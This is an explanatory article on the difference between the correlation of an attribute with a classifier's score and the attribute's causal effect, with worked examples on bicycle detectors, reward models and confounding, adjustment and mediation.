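# Correlation and causal effect: two measures of how a classifier depends on an attribute

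## Two ways to ask whether a classifier depends on an attribute

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, and returns a score for each label it can assign. A bicycle detector, for example, returns an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that a photograph contains a bicycle. People who build or audit classifiers often want to know whether the score depends on a particular property of the input, and there are two common ways to find out. One is to sort existing inputs by whether they have the property and compare the average scores of the two groups. The other is to change the property in an input, leave the rest alone, and see whether the score changes. The two methods can give quite different answers about the same classifier.

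*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment about a bicycle detector. Suppose the presence of a car and the presence of a bicycle have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photographs, but the photographs are varied enough, and the detector good enough, that it has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Photographs with cars will still get higher bicycle scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles. But if someone edits the cars out and runs the detector again, the bicycle scores hardly change. An analyst who looked only at the averages could easily conclude, wrongly, that the detector uses cars to find bicycles. The paper also produces this disagreement between the two measures with trained classifiers.

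An attribute, which many papers call a "concept", is a property of an input that people can name, such as the presence of a car, hair length in a photograph, or politeness in a text. Attributes seldom vary independently. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) counted which objects appear together in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. At least 90% of the photographs that show a skateboard also show a person, and the same is true of surfboards, tennis rackets and handbags. Joint data are natural data like these, in which the attributes keep whatever correlations the world or the collection process gave them.

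### Observing and intervening

Selecting all the photographs with bicycles also brings in streets, daylight and, in the example above, cars. In the first version of the same paper, Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019) state that this selection is conditioning on the bicycle, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an intervention.

An intervention sets an attribute to a chosen value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes it as a process that overrides whatever normally determines a variable and leaves the other causal processes as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(A=a). P(Y | A=1) is the probability of Y among the cases where A equals 1, while P(Y | do(A=1)) is the probability of Y if someone sets A to 1.

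In the encyclopedia entry's example, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2 on any given day. The deficiency raises the probability that she eats a banana from 0.1 to 0.9 and, separately, raises the probability that she gets a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. Bananas have no effect on her migraines, yet the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats one and about 0.12 on other days. If someone else decided whether she eats a banana, without regard to her potassium, the probability of a migraine would be 0.26 either way. The difference between 0.65 and 0.12 arises entirely because she is more likely to be deficient on days when she chooses to eat a banana.

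This problem is called confounding. For a classifier, it means that an attribute occurs together with other features that also affect the output, so comparing averages mixes their influence with the attribute's own. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls confounding the main impediment to causal inference from observational data.

The standard remedy is a randomised experiment. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe an online forum where users can mark their posts with a female or a male icon, and where posts with the female icon get fewer likes. The icon might be responsible, but users who choose the female icon may also write more often about topics that the forum's audience likes less. Comparing average likes cannot separate these explanations. If the forum instead assigns each post's icon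 at random and does not let users change it, neither the topic nor the user can influence which icon a post gets. Apart from chance, the two groups of posts then differ only in the icon, so the difference in average likes estimates the icon's effect.

### The two measures

Let f(X) be the classifier's score on an input X, let A be an attribute that is either present (1) or absent (0), and let E[ ] stand for an average. The first measure, the association, is the difference in mean score between joint-data examples with the attribute and those without it:

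association = E[f(X) | A=1] − E[f(X) | A=0]

The second, the single-attribute effect, is the mean change in score when the attribute alone changes and everything else stays fixed:

single-attribute effect = E[f(X) | do(A=1)] − E[f(X) | do(A=0)]

The formulas differ only in the do-operator. They give the same number unless there is confounding, in which case they differ by an amount that depends on how closely other attributes correlate with A and how much those attributes affect the score.

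The association has several names. Goyal and colleagues call it CONEXP, from "conditional expectation", and use it as a non-causal baseline. As Keith, Jensen and O'Connor note in their review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), statisticians call the same difference, computed from a sample, the "unadjusted" or "naive" estimator of a treatment's effect. It is biased if anything influences both treatment and outcome. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues point out that even with infinite data the naive difference does not in general isolate the attribute's effect, because the correlation exists in the population from which the examples come.

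Researchers who study how to explain classifiers call the single-attribute effect the causal concept effect, or CaCE. Elsewhere in statistics it is called the average treatment effect, where the attribute corresponds to a drug and the score to the patient's outcome. The measure is still used for language models, and *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around it. In *LIBERTy*, however, changing one attribute can also change the attributes that depend on it. For example, if education influences job history in the model of how a CV comes about, changing a candidate's education can also change their job history. The definition above holds job history fixed, so the two procedures can give different numbers.

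Since the effect is an average, one has to choose which inputs to average over. Goyal, Shalit and Kim allow any distribution of images, including one the classifier wasn't trained on, and suggest choosing it to fit the question. To explain a classifier's mistakes, for instance, one can average over the images it got wrong. The effect of cars on a bicycle detector therefore depends on the set of photographs used. An average near zero can also hide large changes in opposite directions on individual inputs, which is one reason Toker and colleagues compute the effect for each text as well as for the whole population.

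### What is different when the object of study is a model

In medicine or social science, the effect of changing a single attribute can never be fully observed. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody can observe the same patient in both conditions at the same moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and randomisation solves it only for averages over groups.

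A trained classifier does not have this limitation, because anyone with access can run it on a photograph and on an altered copy, then compare the two scores. As Feder and colleagues put it, "the causal system is the predictor itself". Goyal and colleagues describe a chain in which attributes such as objects, lighting and camera angle give rise to an image, and the image gives rise to the score. For a fixed classifier, the attributes can affect the score only through the image. The analyst can repeat the step from image to score as often as needed because it is a known computation, but nobody has a full description of how attributes give rise to photographs in the world.

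To measure the effect of an attribute A, an analyst needs a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that are meant to differ only in A. How hard the pair is to make depends on the attribute. An analyst can change the overall brightness of an image with a single operation on the pixels, or remove a car by cutting out the region and filling in the gap. Goyal and colleagues offer a harder case, the effect of maleness on a classifier that detects doctors. The ideal edit would replace every male doctor in the image with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They think this is worth approximating with a model that generates images, but they do not claim that the approximation is exact. The same problem arises with text. Feder and colleagues ask the reader to imagine turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" constant, which is hard even for a fluent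 writer and may not have a clear meaning.

An alternative to editing is statistical adjustment, which compares only natural examples that agree on all the confounding attributes. Goyal and colleagues are pessimistic about using it for images, because an analyst usually cannot list everything that tends to accompany an attribute in a photograph. They add that controlling for some of the confounding is probably better, in most cases, than controlling for none.

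### Spurious features, shortcuts and proxies

A model's reliance on an attribute is how much its output changes when we intervene on that attribute. Three further terms describe how reliance can go wrong.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the link may fail elsewhere. Feder and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patient records at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting markers help predict the diagnosis in the training records. These markers are unlikely to help at a new hospital.

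A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model has learned to rely on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the word for the resulting decision rule, which performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about an attribute and can stand in for it in a model's decisions, as a first name can for gender. Proxies complicate the choice of what to edit. If someone changes the stated gender on a CV but leaves the name, the score may not change even though the model responds to gender through the name.

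Real shortcuts of the kind that the bicycle detector lacks are easy to find. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a classifier trained on COCO that detected tennis rackets in 86.6% of the racket photographs with people in them and in only 41.2% of those without. This comparison may be confounded because it uses natural photographs, in which rackets without players might be smaller or harder to see. When they hid the people in photographs that showed both, leaving the racket in place, the model's prediction changed 63% of the time. This figure is a rate of changed predictions, not a mean change in score, and some of the changes may be responses to the grey box that covered each person. Still, both kinds of evidence suggest that the model's racket detection depends on the presence of people.

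Shetty and colleagues had earlier used software that fills the gap left by a removed object with plausible background. In one photograph, their 2018 keyboard classifier gave a score of 4.67 after they removed the keyboard and 1.99 when they left the keyboard and removed the monitors. These scores are not probabilities and can exceed 1. They also tested a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, and found that removing a car noticeably changed the accuracy of its labels for the road in 21% of cases and for the sidewalk in 22%. Most removals had little effect on the labels for most other objects, which suggests that the missing cars caused these changes, rather than the filled-in background. A car can therefore be irrelevant to one model's output and important to another's, and knowing how often cars appear in the photographs is not enough to tell which.

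More recent language models vary in the same way. Toker and colleagues changed attributes such as a candidate's race in synthetic CVs and compared each model's response with the effect they had built into the data. Models they trained on the data could follow the built-in effects. Some general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic attributes. Toker and colleagues suggest that the developers may have trained these models to respond this way.

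A high correlation between an attribute and a model's score therefore doesn't show that the model relies on the attribute, since the attribute may merely accompany whatever does affect the score. Reber and colleagues make this point about reward models, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. Suppose the strongly negative answers in a dataset also tend to contain more typos and sloppy formatting. Comparing average rewards would then count the effect of the typos as an effect of sentiment, and could show a large effect even for a reward model that is completely insensitive to sentiment.

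A classifier can also depend on an attribute without a high correlation between that attribute and its output. Suppose a reward model favours both positive answers and long ones, and the positive answers in the dataset happen to be short. The two effects may cancel in the averages, leaving a correlation close to zero even though the model relies substantially on sentiment. An attribute may also vary too little in the available data for a comparison of averages to detect its effect, even if the model would respond strongly to a change in it. The correlation between an attribute and the correct label in the training data is a somewhat better guide to what a model will come to rely on, because using a correlated attribute helps the model predict the labels during training. But Plumb and colleagues say that when a model relies on the wrong object, a strong correlation of this kind is often but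 not always present.

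## Why the two numbers differ

A short derivation gives the exact gap between the association and the single-attribute effect. Let f(A,Z) be the classifier's score, where A is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent, and Z is everything else about the input. If A is the presence of a car in a photograph, Z includes the bicycles, the street and the light. Then f(1,Z) is the score with the car in the picture, and f(0,Z) is the score for the same picture without it.

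### The derivation

The association compares photographs that have cars with photographs that lack them, each as they are:

association = E[f(1,Z) | A=1] − E[f(0,Z) | A=0]

Now imagine editing the cars out of the photographs that have them. The mean score of the edited photographs would be E[f(0,Z) | A=1]. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back changes nothing in total, but it splits the association into two parts:

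association = E[f(1,Z) − f(0,Z) | A=1] + ( E[f(0,Z) | A=1] − E[f(0,Z) | A=0] )

The first part is the mean effect of the attribute on the examples that have it, called the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). The second part, the baseline term, compares the two groups with the attribute absent from both, so it is not an effect of the attribute. For example, if photographs with cars contain bicycles more often than photographs without cars, a bicycle detector will score the car photographs higher even after the cars are removed, and the baseline term is positive.

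Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the same identity for medical and social data and calls the second part, the baseline term, selection bias. Ding notes that this term can be arbitrarily large when the outcome is unbounded. Most classifiers output a probability between 0 and 1, which limits the term, but the scores of many reward models are unbounded.

The average treatment effect on the untreated, or ATU, is the mean effect among examples that lack the attribute, E[f(1,Z) − f(0,Z) | A=0]. For photographs, the ATT measures how much the cars already present change the classifier's output, and the ATU measures how much adding cars to photographs without them would change it. Reber and colleagues estimate both for reward models and warn that the two can differ substantially, so an analyst has to choose the one that fits the question. An experiment that only removes objects,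 like the one in which Plumb and colleagues hid people in photographs of tennis rackets, gives no information about the ATU.

The single-attribute effect averages over everyone. If a share p of the examples has the attribute, the average effect is p × ATT + (1−p) × ATU. Rearranging this gives ATT = average effect + (1−p) × (ATT − ATU), and substituting that into the identity above yields the full decomposition:

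association = average effect + baseline term + (1−p) × (ATT − ATU)

The last term appears only when the attribute has a different effect on the examples that have it than on those that lack it.

Cunningham's online chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* illustrates all three terms with ten invented Covid patients and a doctor who knows in advance whether each would live longer with or without a ventilator. Averaged over all ten, a ventilator adds 0.6 years of life. The doctor gives ventilators to the five patients who benefit, and those five live 0.4 years less, on average, than the other five. They were much sicker to begin with, and if no one had received a ventilator, they would have lived 4.8 years less than the others. They also gain 4.4 years from the ventilator, whereas the other five would have lost 3.2, and half of that difference is 3.8. The three terms add up to the observed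 difference: 0.6 − 4.8 + 3.8 = −0.4. Comparing the two groups' averages would therefore suggest that ventilators shorten life, even though their average effect across the ten patients is positive and the doctor made every decision correctly.

Nobody could compute these terms for real patients, but an analyst can compute them for a classifier by editing the photographs. The analyst removes the cars from the photographs that have them, runs the classifier again, and compares the new scores with its scores on photographs that never had cars. The difference is the baseline term, apart from any error caused by flaws in the editing.

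### Four models, one set of photographs

Suppose that in a set of 100 photographs, 45 show both a car and a bicycle, 5 show only a car, 5 show only a bicycle, and 45 show neither. A bicycle therefore appears in 90% of the photographs with a car and 10% of those without one. The correlation between cars and bicycles is 0.8, as in Goyal and colleagues' thought experiment. To keep the arithmetic simple, let Z be only the presence of a bicycle, and suppose that nothing else affects the score.

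A plain bicycle detector has the formula f = 0.2 + 0.5Z. It returns 0.7 if there is a bicycle and 0.2 if there is not, whether or not there is a car. Its mean score is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65 on photographs with cars and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25 on photographs without them. The association is 0.40 and the effect of the car is zero, so the whole association is baseline.

This can happen with a trained network too. In the first version of their paper, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they switched the colours in the test images, they found that colour had no effect on the network's output. But if a network correctly classifies bars coloured like those in the training images, it will still give green bars much higher "vertical" scores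 than red ones, on average.

The second model detects motorway scenes. A car raises its score and a bicycle lowers it: f = 0.5 + 0.4A − 0.5Z. Photographs with cars usually also contain a bicycle, so the two effects cancel in the average. The mean score is 0.45 both with and without cars, so the association is zero, but adding a car to any photograph raises its score by 0.40.

The third is a bicycle detector that works slightly less well when there is a car in the picture, perhaps because cars hide parts of bicycles. Its formula is f = 0.2 − 0.1A + 0.5Z. The mean score is 0.55 with cars and 0.25 without, an association of +0.30, although a car lowers the score of every photograph by 0.10. The association is positive because bicycles appear more often in photographs with cars, which adds 0.40 to the difference between the means.

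In all three models the car has the same effect on every photograph, so the ATT and the ATU are equal. A fourth model, which detects busy streets, has the score f = 0.2 + 0.5AZ, so a car adds 0.5 if there is a bicycle and nothing otherwise. Nine in ten of the photographs with cars have bicycles, so the ATT is 0.45. One in ten of the others do, so the ATU is 0.05, and the average effect is 0.25. The baseline term is zero because the score without a car is always 0.2, so the association equals the ATT, 0.45. It overestimates the average effect on all photographs by 0.20.

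| Model | Formula | Association | Average effect | Baseline term | ATT | ATU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bicycle detector | 0.2 + 0.5Z | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway detector | 0.5 + 0.4A − 0.5Z | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bicycle detector hindered by cars | 0.2 − 0.1A + 0.5Z | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Busy-street detector | 0.2 + 0.5AZ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

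### The linear case

The first three formulas are linear, meaning that the score is a constant plus bA plus cZ. The decomposition then becomes very simple. The effect of the attribute is b for every input, and the baseline term is c multiplied by the difference in the mean of Z between the two groups:

association = b + c × ( E[Z | A=1] − E[Z | A=0] )

In the photographs above, that difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The hindered detector therefore has an association of −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.30. If several other features matter, each adds a product of the same kind.

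This is a standard result about regression. The slope on A is the association when the score is regressed on A alone, and b when Z is included. The difference between the two slopes is the coefficient of Z times the slope of Z on A. Economists call this formula omitted-variable bias (*Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding*, 2025), and statisticians call it Cochran's formula (*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, 2022). In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2021) extend it to models that need not be linear in the recorded features. They find that the more of the outcome's variation the recorded features explain, the smaller the bias from unrecorded features can be.

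In the formula, the sign reverses when the product has the opposite sign to b and is larger in size. For the hindered detector, this happens when the difference in bicycle frequency between the two groups exceeds 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the association is zero, and in a set where cars and bicycles occur independently it is −0.10, the true effect. If bicycles were rarer in photographs with cars, by the same margin of 0.8, the association would be −0.50. The association varies even though the detector is the same in every case, so an association measured on one dataset is little help in predicting the association on another, unless the attributes occur together in the same way in both.

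The average effect can also change from one dataset to another, though for a different reason. A car's average effect on the busy-street detector is 0.5 times the share of photographs with bicycles, so it is larger in a collection with more bicycles. The average effect in the linear models is the same in every dataset.

### Correlation coefficients

Many studies report a correlation coefficient between the attribute and the score instead of a difference in means. For a binary attribute, the two are related by

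correlation = difference in means × (standard deviation of A) / (standard deviation of f)

For the hindered detector on the original photographs, the standard deviation is 0.5 for A and about 0.21 for the score, so the correlation is about +0.71. Now suppose someone decides by coin toss whether each photograph shows a car, regardless of whether it shows a bicycle. The difference in means becomes −0.10, the standard deviation of the score rises to about 0.25, and the correlation is about −0.20.

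The change of sign is the same as before, but the sizes are hard to compare because the coefficient also depends on how much A and f vary. If the coin is biased so that only one photograph in ten shows a car, the correlation shrinks from −0.20 to about −0.12, although a car still lowers the score by 0.10. If every photograph contains a bicycle, the car is the only thing that varies, and the correlation is exactly −1. That would look like total dependence on cars, but the effect is still 0.10. The difference between a correlation on joint data and one from an experiment therefore reflects both the confounding and the change in spread. Differences in means and regression slopes avoid the problem of spread because they are in the units of the score.

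When an attribute has many possible values, as brightness does, correlation can also miss a dependence because it measures only the linear part of a relationship. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the textbook example of Y = X², where X follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The correlation is zero although X determines Y completely. Similarly, a classifier that gives high scores to both very dark and very bright images could show no correlation with brightness, even in a randomised experiment. Comparing mean scores at several levels of brightness would reveal the dependence.

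### When the measures coincide

If the attribute occurs independently of everything else in the input, the examples with it and the examples without it have the same distribution of Z. The baseline term is then zero, and the ATT and the ATU are equal, so the association equals the average effect. Randomisation creates this independence. Ding stresses that it balances the outcomes the two groups would have had under either treatment, which is a much stronger guarantee than balancing only the recorded features.

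Raskutti and colleagues state the conditions formally. The attribute's value must be assigned independently of the potential outcomes, the observed outcome must be the potential outcome for the assigned value, and every value considered must have a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, the outcome has the same distribution among cases with a given value as it would if every case were set to that value. The attribute is therefore associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on the outcome's distribution.

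More data of the same kind cannot substitute for this independence. Cunningham simulates 100,000 patients whose average benefit from a ventilator is 0.59 years. When an all-knowing doctor assigns the ventilators, the difference in means is 0.24 years. When an indifferent doctor gives them to the first 50,000 patients who arrive, it is 0.56 years, which differs from the true effect only by chance because the order of arrival is unrelated to how the patients would fare.

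The two measures can agree without full independence, because only confounding features create a gap between them. Even if cars always appear with road markings, for example, the markings do not distort the comparison when the detector ignores them. The measures can also agree by accident, when the contributions of several confounding features cancel, but that agreement is unlikely to hold on a different dataset.

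A model can depend on an attribute even when both numbers are zero. For example, a model might return 1 if a photograph shows a car or a bicycle but not both, and 0 otherwise. Raskutti and colleagues use this function, called exclusive or, to show that a feature can be unrelated to an outcome on its own yet matter once another feature is known. On the photographs above, the output's association with cars and the average effect of cars are both zero, but adding or removing a car always changes the output. The ATT is −0.8 and the ATU is +0.8, which is a good reason to report them separately.

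### Recovering the effect from joint data

Statistical adjustment can sometimes recover the effect without any editing. One splits the data by the value of Z, computes the difference in mean score within each part, and then averages the differences:

effect = Σ over z of ( E[f | A=1, Z=z] − E[f | A=0, Z=z] ) × P(Z=z)

For the hindered detector, photographs with bicycles have a mean score of 0.6 with a car and 0.7 without. For photographs without bicycles, the means are 0.1 and 0.2. The difference is −0.10 in both groups, so the average is also −0.10. For the busy-street detector, the difference is 0.5 with bicycles and 0 without, and weighting the two equally gives 0.25. Weighting them by the shares of car photographs with and without bicycles, 0.9 and 0.1, gives the ATT of 0.45. Reversing those weights gives the ATU.

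As Ding points out, the unadjusted association uses the same within-group means as adjustment does. It mismeasures the causal effect because it averages them over a different distribution of Z for each group, while adjustment uses a single distribution for both. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe this use of a single distribution in terms of an intervention. Setting one input by hand breaks its link with the other inputs, so the others keep their overall distribution, including any correlations among themselves.

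Matching pairs each photograph that has a car with one that has no car but has the same recorded features, then averages the differences in score. Because the search starts from the photographs with cars, the result estimates the ATT. In the example, 45 photographs show both a car and a bicycle, but only 5 show a bicycle and no car, so each of the 5 has to be used as a match nine times.

Both methods need a record of every feature that matters. Ding calls the assumption that nothing is missing "fundamentally untestable" in observational data. With a classifier, researchers can check this assumption, at least for editable attributes, by making a few dozen careful edits and comparing the result with the adjusted estimate.

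The record also has to be accurate. Suppose the bicycle tags are wrong for one photograph in ten, at random. Adjusting for the tags then gives the hindered detector an effect of about +0.14, which is closer to the truth than +0.30 but still has the wrong sign. Among photographs tagged as having a bicycle, about 99% of those with cars actually contain a bicycle, compared with only half of those without cars, so much of the confounding remains within each group. Tags produced by people or by another model often contain errors at this rate or worse, and an analyst who adjusts for them may mistakenly think the result is free of confounding.

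Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, describe when an attribute's effect on the label can be worked out from ordinary data despite unrecorded confounders. This is possible if annotators assign labels from the text or image alone and one knows how inputs would look after an intervention on the attribute. A classifier's score meets the first condition because it is computed from the input alone. Meeting the second still requires solving the problem of how to edit the inputs.

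The other requirement is enough examples of every combination, which statisticians call overlap. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) define overlap for texts to mean that the feature has some chance of being present and some chance of being absent, whatever the rest of the text is. They observe that a text about a happy incident will almost never contain the word "kill", so there are hardly any happy texts with the word to compare with those without it.

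When a combination is rare, the adjusted estimate depends heavily on a few examples. One common form of adjustment weights each example by one over the probability of its attribute value given its other features. Only 5 of the 50 photographs without bicycles show a car, so each of those 5 gets a weight of 10, while a photograph with both objects gets a weight of about 1.1. If one of the 5 has a score 0.5 too high for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect, averaged over 100 photographs, changes by 0.05, which is half the size of the effect being measured. If the probability were 1% instead of 10%, the weight would be 100.

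Bansal and Sharma tested three estimators at different levels of overlap, using two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT. They estimated the effect of a text feature on the label, not on a classifier's output, but the statistical difficulty is the same. With DistilBERT and a true effect of 0.30, every estimator's error was more than twice as large at 1% overlap as at 10%. A method that avoids dividing by estimated probabilities did much better than the other two at 5%, but its estimates were still far off at 1%. Kumar and colleagues also report that estimates become error-prone when the spurious correlation is high. A more capable language model might read the texts better, but it would still have as few of the rare examples to learn from.

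If a combination is missing, an analyst can still produce an estimate by assuming a formula and extrapolating. Suppose the set contains no photographs with a bicycle and no car. An additive formula, in which a car changes the score by the same amount everywhere, estimates the missing score from the other three groups. For the hindered detector it predicts 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is correct. For the busy-street detector it predicts 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.7, but the model would actually return 0.2. The analyst would wrongly conclude that cars have no effect on that detector, and could not detect the error from the available photographs.

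### Features that always agree

Janzing and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two binary features, x1 and x2, are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the function is f = x1. The function doesn't use x2. Yet the mean output is 1 among examples with x2 = 1 and 0 among those with x2 = 0, so the association between x2 and the output is as large as it can be. If someone sets x2 by hand and leaves x1 alone, the mean output is 1/2 for either value of x2, so the effect is zero.

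A model that computes f = x2 returns the same output as the first model on every example in the data. Any statistic calculated from those examples and outputs, whether a correlation, a regression or an adjusted difference, is therefore the same for both. Under intervention, however, the first model responds fully to x1 and not at all to x2, while the second does the reverse. Adjustment cannot reveal this difference because it would need examples in which x1 stays the same while x2 varies. A larger sample would not provide them, since it would contain only the same two cases.

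There are also models in between. Raskutti and colleagues consider two identical continuous features and the function f = ½x1 + ½x2, which again matches the other two on all the data. Given either feature, the other adds no information about the output, so a test on the data would show each to be dispensable. But the function depends on both. It returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), but the data can't reveal this difference because they never include the point (2, 0).

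They also prove that the data can reveal whether the output depends on a feature anywhere in the range that the data cover, provided that the output is a sufficiently smooth function of continuous features and that the feature still varies over a suitable range when all the others are fixed. A classifier's score is usually an exact function of its input, so for attributes of this kind, the variation condition is the one that tends to fail. A similar non-identification theorem applies to attributes read from a model's internal activations.

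Someone with access to the model can distinguish f = x1 from f = x2 with one query, because on the input (1, 0) the model returns 1 if f = x1 and 0 if f = x2. This input is off-distribution because its two values never occur together in natural data.

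## What it means to change only one attribute

One query is enough to tell f = x1 from f = x2 because x1 and x2 are numbers, and we can set either one without changing the other. Hair length, politeness and gender are harder to set. Measuring a model's reliance on such an attribute by intervention requires three premises: the experimenter can change the attribute, can do so without changing anything else, and gets an input on which the model's behaviour matters. If all three hold, a change in the output shows that the model relies on the attribute. Epidemiologists, philosophers and legal scholars have long argued over versions of these premises, and much of what they say applies to classifiers, though most of them were not writing about classifiers.

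### Changing the attribute

Helpfulness is a good test of the first premise. Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite answers and then compare the rewards, and they point out that the wording of the instruction partly determines what the attribute is. A researcher can ask the model for a more helpful answer, or for a more helpful answer that adds relevant information or clarification. Suppose a reward model favours long answers. Its reward will rise sharply for the second kind of rewrite, but may fall when an edit makes an answer more helpful by cutting it down to the one fact the user needed. Both changes in reward are equally valid measures of the effect of helpfulness.

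The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made the general point in a 2016 paper on whether water kills. *Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019) describes the example. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow deduced that people were dying from the water. But "does drinking water kill?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how much water, from which pump, on which dates, and compared with drinking what instead. The answer even depends on whether the drinkers start rehydration treatment when they fall ill. Hernán advises adding such details "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

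Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use invented numbers to show how misleading the vagueness can be. Total cholesterol has two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The total is "medium" if exactly one of them is high. If that one is LDL, the probability of heart disease is 0.8, and if it is HDL, the probability is 0.1. The probability in the population as a whole is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could raise or lower the risk, depending on which component is high. A randomised trial would measure the effect of whichever drug the researchers used, but nothing in the data would show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

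Natural examples have a similar ambiguity. With the same numbers, people whose total cholesterol is medium without treatment have a risk of about 0.61, because a medium total more often comes from high LDL. An association is therefore an average over versions of the attribute, weighted by how often each occurs naturally.

Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines let the risk of heart disease depend only on the total, so every way of reaching "medium" gives a risk of 0.3. The effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, still varies with the method. An intervention can therefore be precise enough for one outcome but too vague for another. VanderWeele (2018), in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, calls an intervention well defined relative to a particular outcome, exposure, setting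 and population if each individual has a single value of the outcome, or a single distribution of values, under it. By this standard, "make the image darker" is well defined for a model whose output depends only on average brightness, but not for one whose output depends on shadows.

Researchers disagree about how precisely an intervention must be defined. According to *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, many hold that a variable is suitable for causal study only if interventions on it are well defined. Hernán and Taubman had applied such a standard to obesity, arguing that exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently even if they bring a person to the same body mass index. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) object that obesity and hypertension would then no longer count as causes, although epidemiologists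 have long and successfully treated them as such. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Judea Pearl agrees that body mass index is a coarse proxy for obesity, which consists of many factors, but replies that the difficulty of measuring those factors does not make their effect ill defined.

This dispute matters less for classifiers. In medicine, each further version of a treatment needs another trial, but an experimenter with a reward model can make an answer more helpful in five different ways in an afternoon and report all five effects. If the effects agree, it seems fair to speak of the effect of helpfulness. If they don't, the experimenter can name the edits separately or define the effect for a stated mixture of versions, as VanderWeele and Hernán describe for medical treatments. The first premise therefore holds for specific edits, but experimenters have to check case by case whether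 it holds for the attribute those edits are meant to change.

### Changing it alone

Some attributes exclude others. A photograph that shows a street at midnight cannot also show it at noon, so nobody can add "night" and leave "day" unchanged. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may fail in such cases. They also define the effect of changing an attribute from one of several values to another, so an experimenter can treat time of day as one attribute and report the effect of going from noon to midnight. Other attributes include one another, as "animal" includes "dog". If a photograph's only animal is a dog, removing the dog also removes "animal". An experimenter can replace the dog with a cat, but that measures the effect of a dog compared with a cat rather than with no animal.

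The harder cases are attributes that influence other attributes. Suppose a classifier scores portraits for how friendly the person looks, with the formula

score = 0.20 + 0.05F + 0.01H + 0.10M

where F is 1 for typically female facial features and 0 for typically male ones, H is hair length in centimetres, and M is 1 if the person wears makeup. Suppose also that women's hair is 30 cm long on average and men's 10 cm, that 60% of women and 10% of men wear makeup, and that these differences are consequences of gender, through custom and expectation. The mean score is then 0.61 for women and 0.31 for men. "The effect of gender" could refer to several parts of this difference:

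| Effect | Face | Hair | Makeup | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | changes | changes | changes | 0.30 |
| Direct | changes | stays | stays | 0.05 |
| Through hair | stays | changes | stays | 0.20 |
| Direct and through hair | changes | changes | stays | 0.25 |

The total effect includes everything that follows from the change. The direct effect, which is the single-attribute effect, excludes all the consequences that the analyst has listed separately, here hair and makeup. A path-specific effect includes the consequences that follow some routes but not others, as in the last two rows.

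The association between gender and the score in this example is also 0.30. The 0.25 that comes from hair and makeup can be treated as confounding or as part of the effect of gender, depending on the question. Finding out what the classifier responds to requires separating facial features from hair, but someone who wants to know how differently it treats women and men may well want the total. The total effect also depends on how gender affects people's hair and makeup, so it would change if fashions did, even if the classifier stayed the same.

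In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) separate three components: the classifier, a mapping from attributes to inputs, and a causal model of how the attributes influence one another. They apply the framework to face classifiers and stress that a reader must interpret an explanation under the assumptions used to produce it. If an analyst knows only part of the causal model, the framework can give a range of answers instead of a single number.

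The rows of the table add up because the formula is linear. Suppose instead that female facial features raise the score by 0.10 for a person with short hair and have no effect for a person with long hair. The controlled direct effect, which sets everyone's hair to the same length, is then 0.10 for short hair and 0 for long hair. The natural direct effect keeps each person's hair as it is. If 80% of men and 20% of women have short hair, the natural direct effect is 0.08 starting from the men's portraits and 0.02 starting from the women's.

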